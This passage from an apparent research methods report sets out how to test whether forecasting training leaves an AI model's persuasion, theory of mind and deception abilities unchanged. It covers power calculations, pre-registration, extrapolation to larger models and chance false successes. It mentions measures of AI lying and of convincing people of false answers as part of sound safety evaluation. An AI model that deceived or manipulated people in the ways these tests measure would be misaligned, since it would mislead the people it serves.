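A claim that every score is flat requires all the tests to pass. This doesn't increase the risk of a false claim, so it needs no correction for multiple tests, but it does make a true claim harder to establish. If each of nine independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of passing when nothing has changed, all nine will pass only 13 per cent of the time. The experimenter should therefore choose one main test for each ability named in the separability claim. Suitable tests are the hidden condition of MindGames for theory of mind, attitude change for persuasion,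 and convincing people of false answers for deception. Three independent tests with 80 per cent power would all pass 51 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent requires about 93 per cent power on each. For attitude change with a 2-point margin, that means about 3,700 listeners per arm, before allowing for variation between runs.

The remaining tests are still useful. A 10-point rise on MASK's measure of lying would be alarming even if all three main tests showed no change, and the experimenter should follow it up with new runs before claiming that the abilities separate.

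Pre-registration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan should fix the main tests, the margin for each, the smallest useful forecasting gain, the number of runs and listeners, the level of elicitation, and the gain that the positive controls must show. It should also state the conclusion to be drawn from each pattern of results. Otherwise, an experimenter could explain away a rise in theory-of-mind scores as better reasoning if they hoped for separation, or treat it as proof of transfer if they feared that.

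The plan must also prevent the experimenter from adding runs until a test passes. The European Medicines Agency warns that changing the sample size partway through can substantially increase false claims of equivalence, even when the person deciding can't see which group is which. Unexpected problems will still occur. Singh handled them by freezing the protocol before each analysis and publishing dated amendments, so readers could see what had changed. Dalmiere and colleagues did not pre-register their study, which they attribute to an oversight. When their data violated an assumption of the planned analysis, they added other analyses and disclosed that the results had influenced the choice.

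### Extending the result to larger models

A developer might hope to predict the result for a model with about 500 billion weights by testing two smaller sizes, but the prediction would be very uncertain. Suppose total uplift in persuasion is 0.5 points at 8 billion weights and 1.0 at 32 billion, each with a standard error of 0.7. If uplift grows by the same amount each time the model becomes four times larger, it reaches 2.0 points at 512 billion. The standard error of that prediction is

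0.7 × √(3² + 2²) = 2.5,

because the calculation takes three times the larger model's result and subtracts twice the smaller one's. The 90 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, which includes both a harmless change and a very large one. It also takes the straight-line growth for granted, which two sizes can't test.

Transfer may well not increase linearly with model size. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, selecting the most persuasive replies helped open models much more than commercial ones, so an effect can be smaller in a model that has already had extensive training. Transfer could also appear suddenly if only large models can use what they learn from forecasting. A developer who wants to rely on the abilities being separate in a large model should test that model, and use smaller ones mainly to choose the training questions and find faults in the tests.

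### Why one success counts for more than many failures

The abilities are separable if some training method can produce useful gains in forecasting without a meaningful gain in persuasion or theory of mind. One clear example would establish this, even if most methods raise persuasion. To prove the opposite, researchers would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet, for every mixture of questions, reward and model size.

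Repeated failures to separate the abilities are still evidence that few methods can. If ten methods chosen at random from all possible methods failed, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 26 per cent of methods would succeed. But researchers tend to copy one another, so their methods aren't a random sample, and ten failures might share a single cause, such as a reliance on political news. To argue that separation is impossible, researchers would need a theoretical reason why any system that forecasts people's decisions well must also become better at influencing them.

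A single convincing case of separation is harder to obtain than this logic suggests because, as Lakens points out, a badly run experiment can easily find no effect. A weak prompt, inattentive listeners or a test that the model has already mastered would each make the abilities appear to separate. Better elicitation a year later could reveal a gain that the original team missed.

An apparent separation can also arise by chance, and this becomes more likely as more teams look for one. When a method's true uplift is exactly at the margin, an equivalence test wrongly passes it up to 5 per cent of the time. If 20 teams each tried such a method, the chance of at least one false success could be as high as 64 per cent, and a paper reporting one would probably attract the most attention. Before anyone relies on an apparent separation, an independent team should repeat the same training with new runs,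 new listeners and its own attempt at elicitation.
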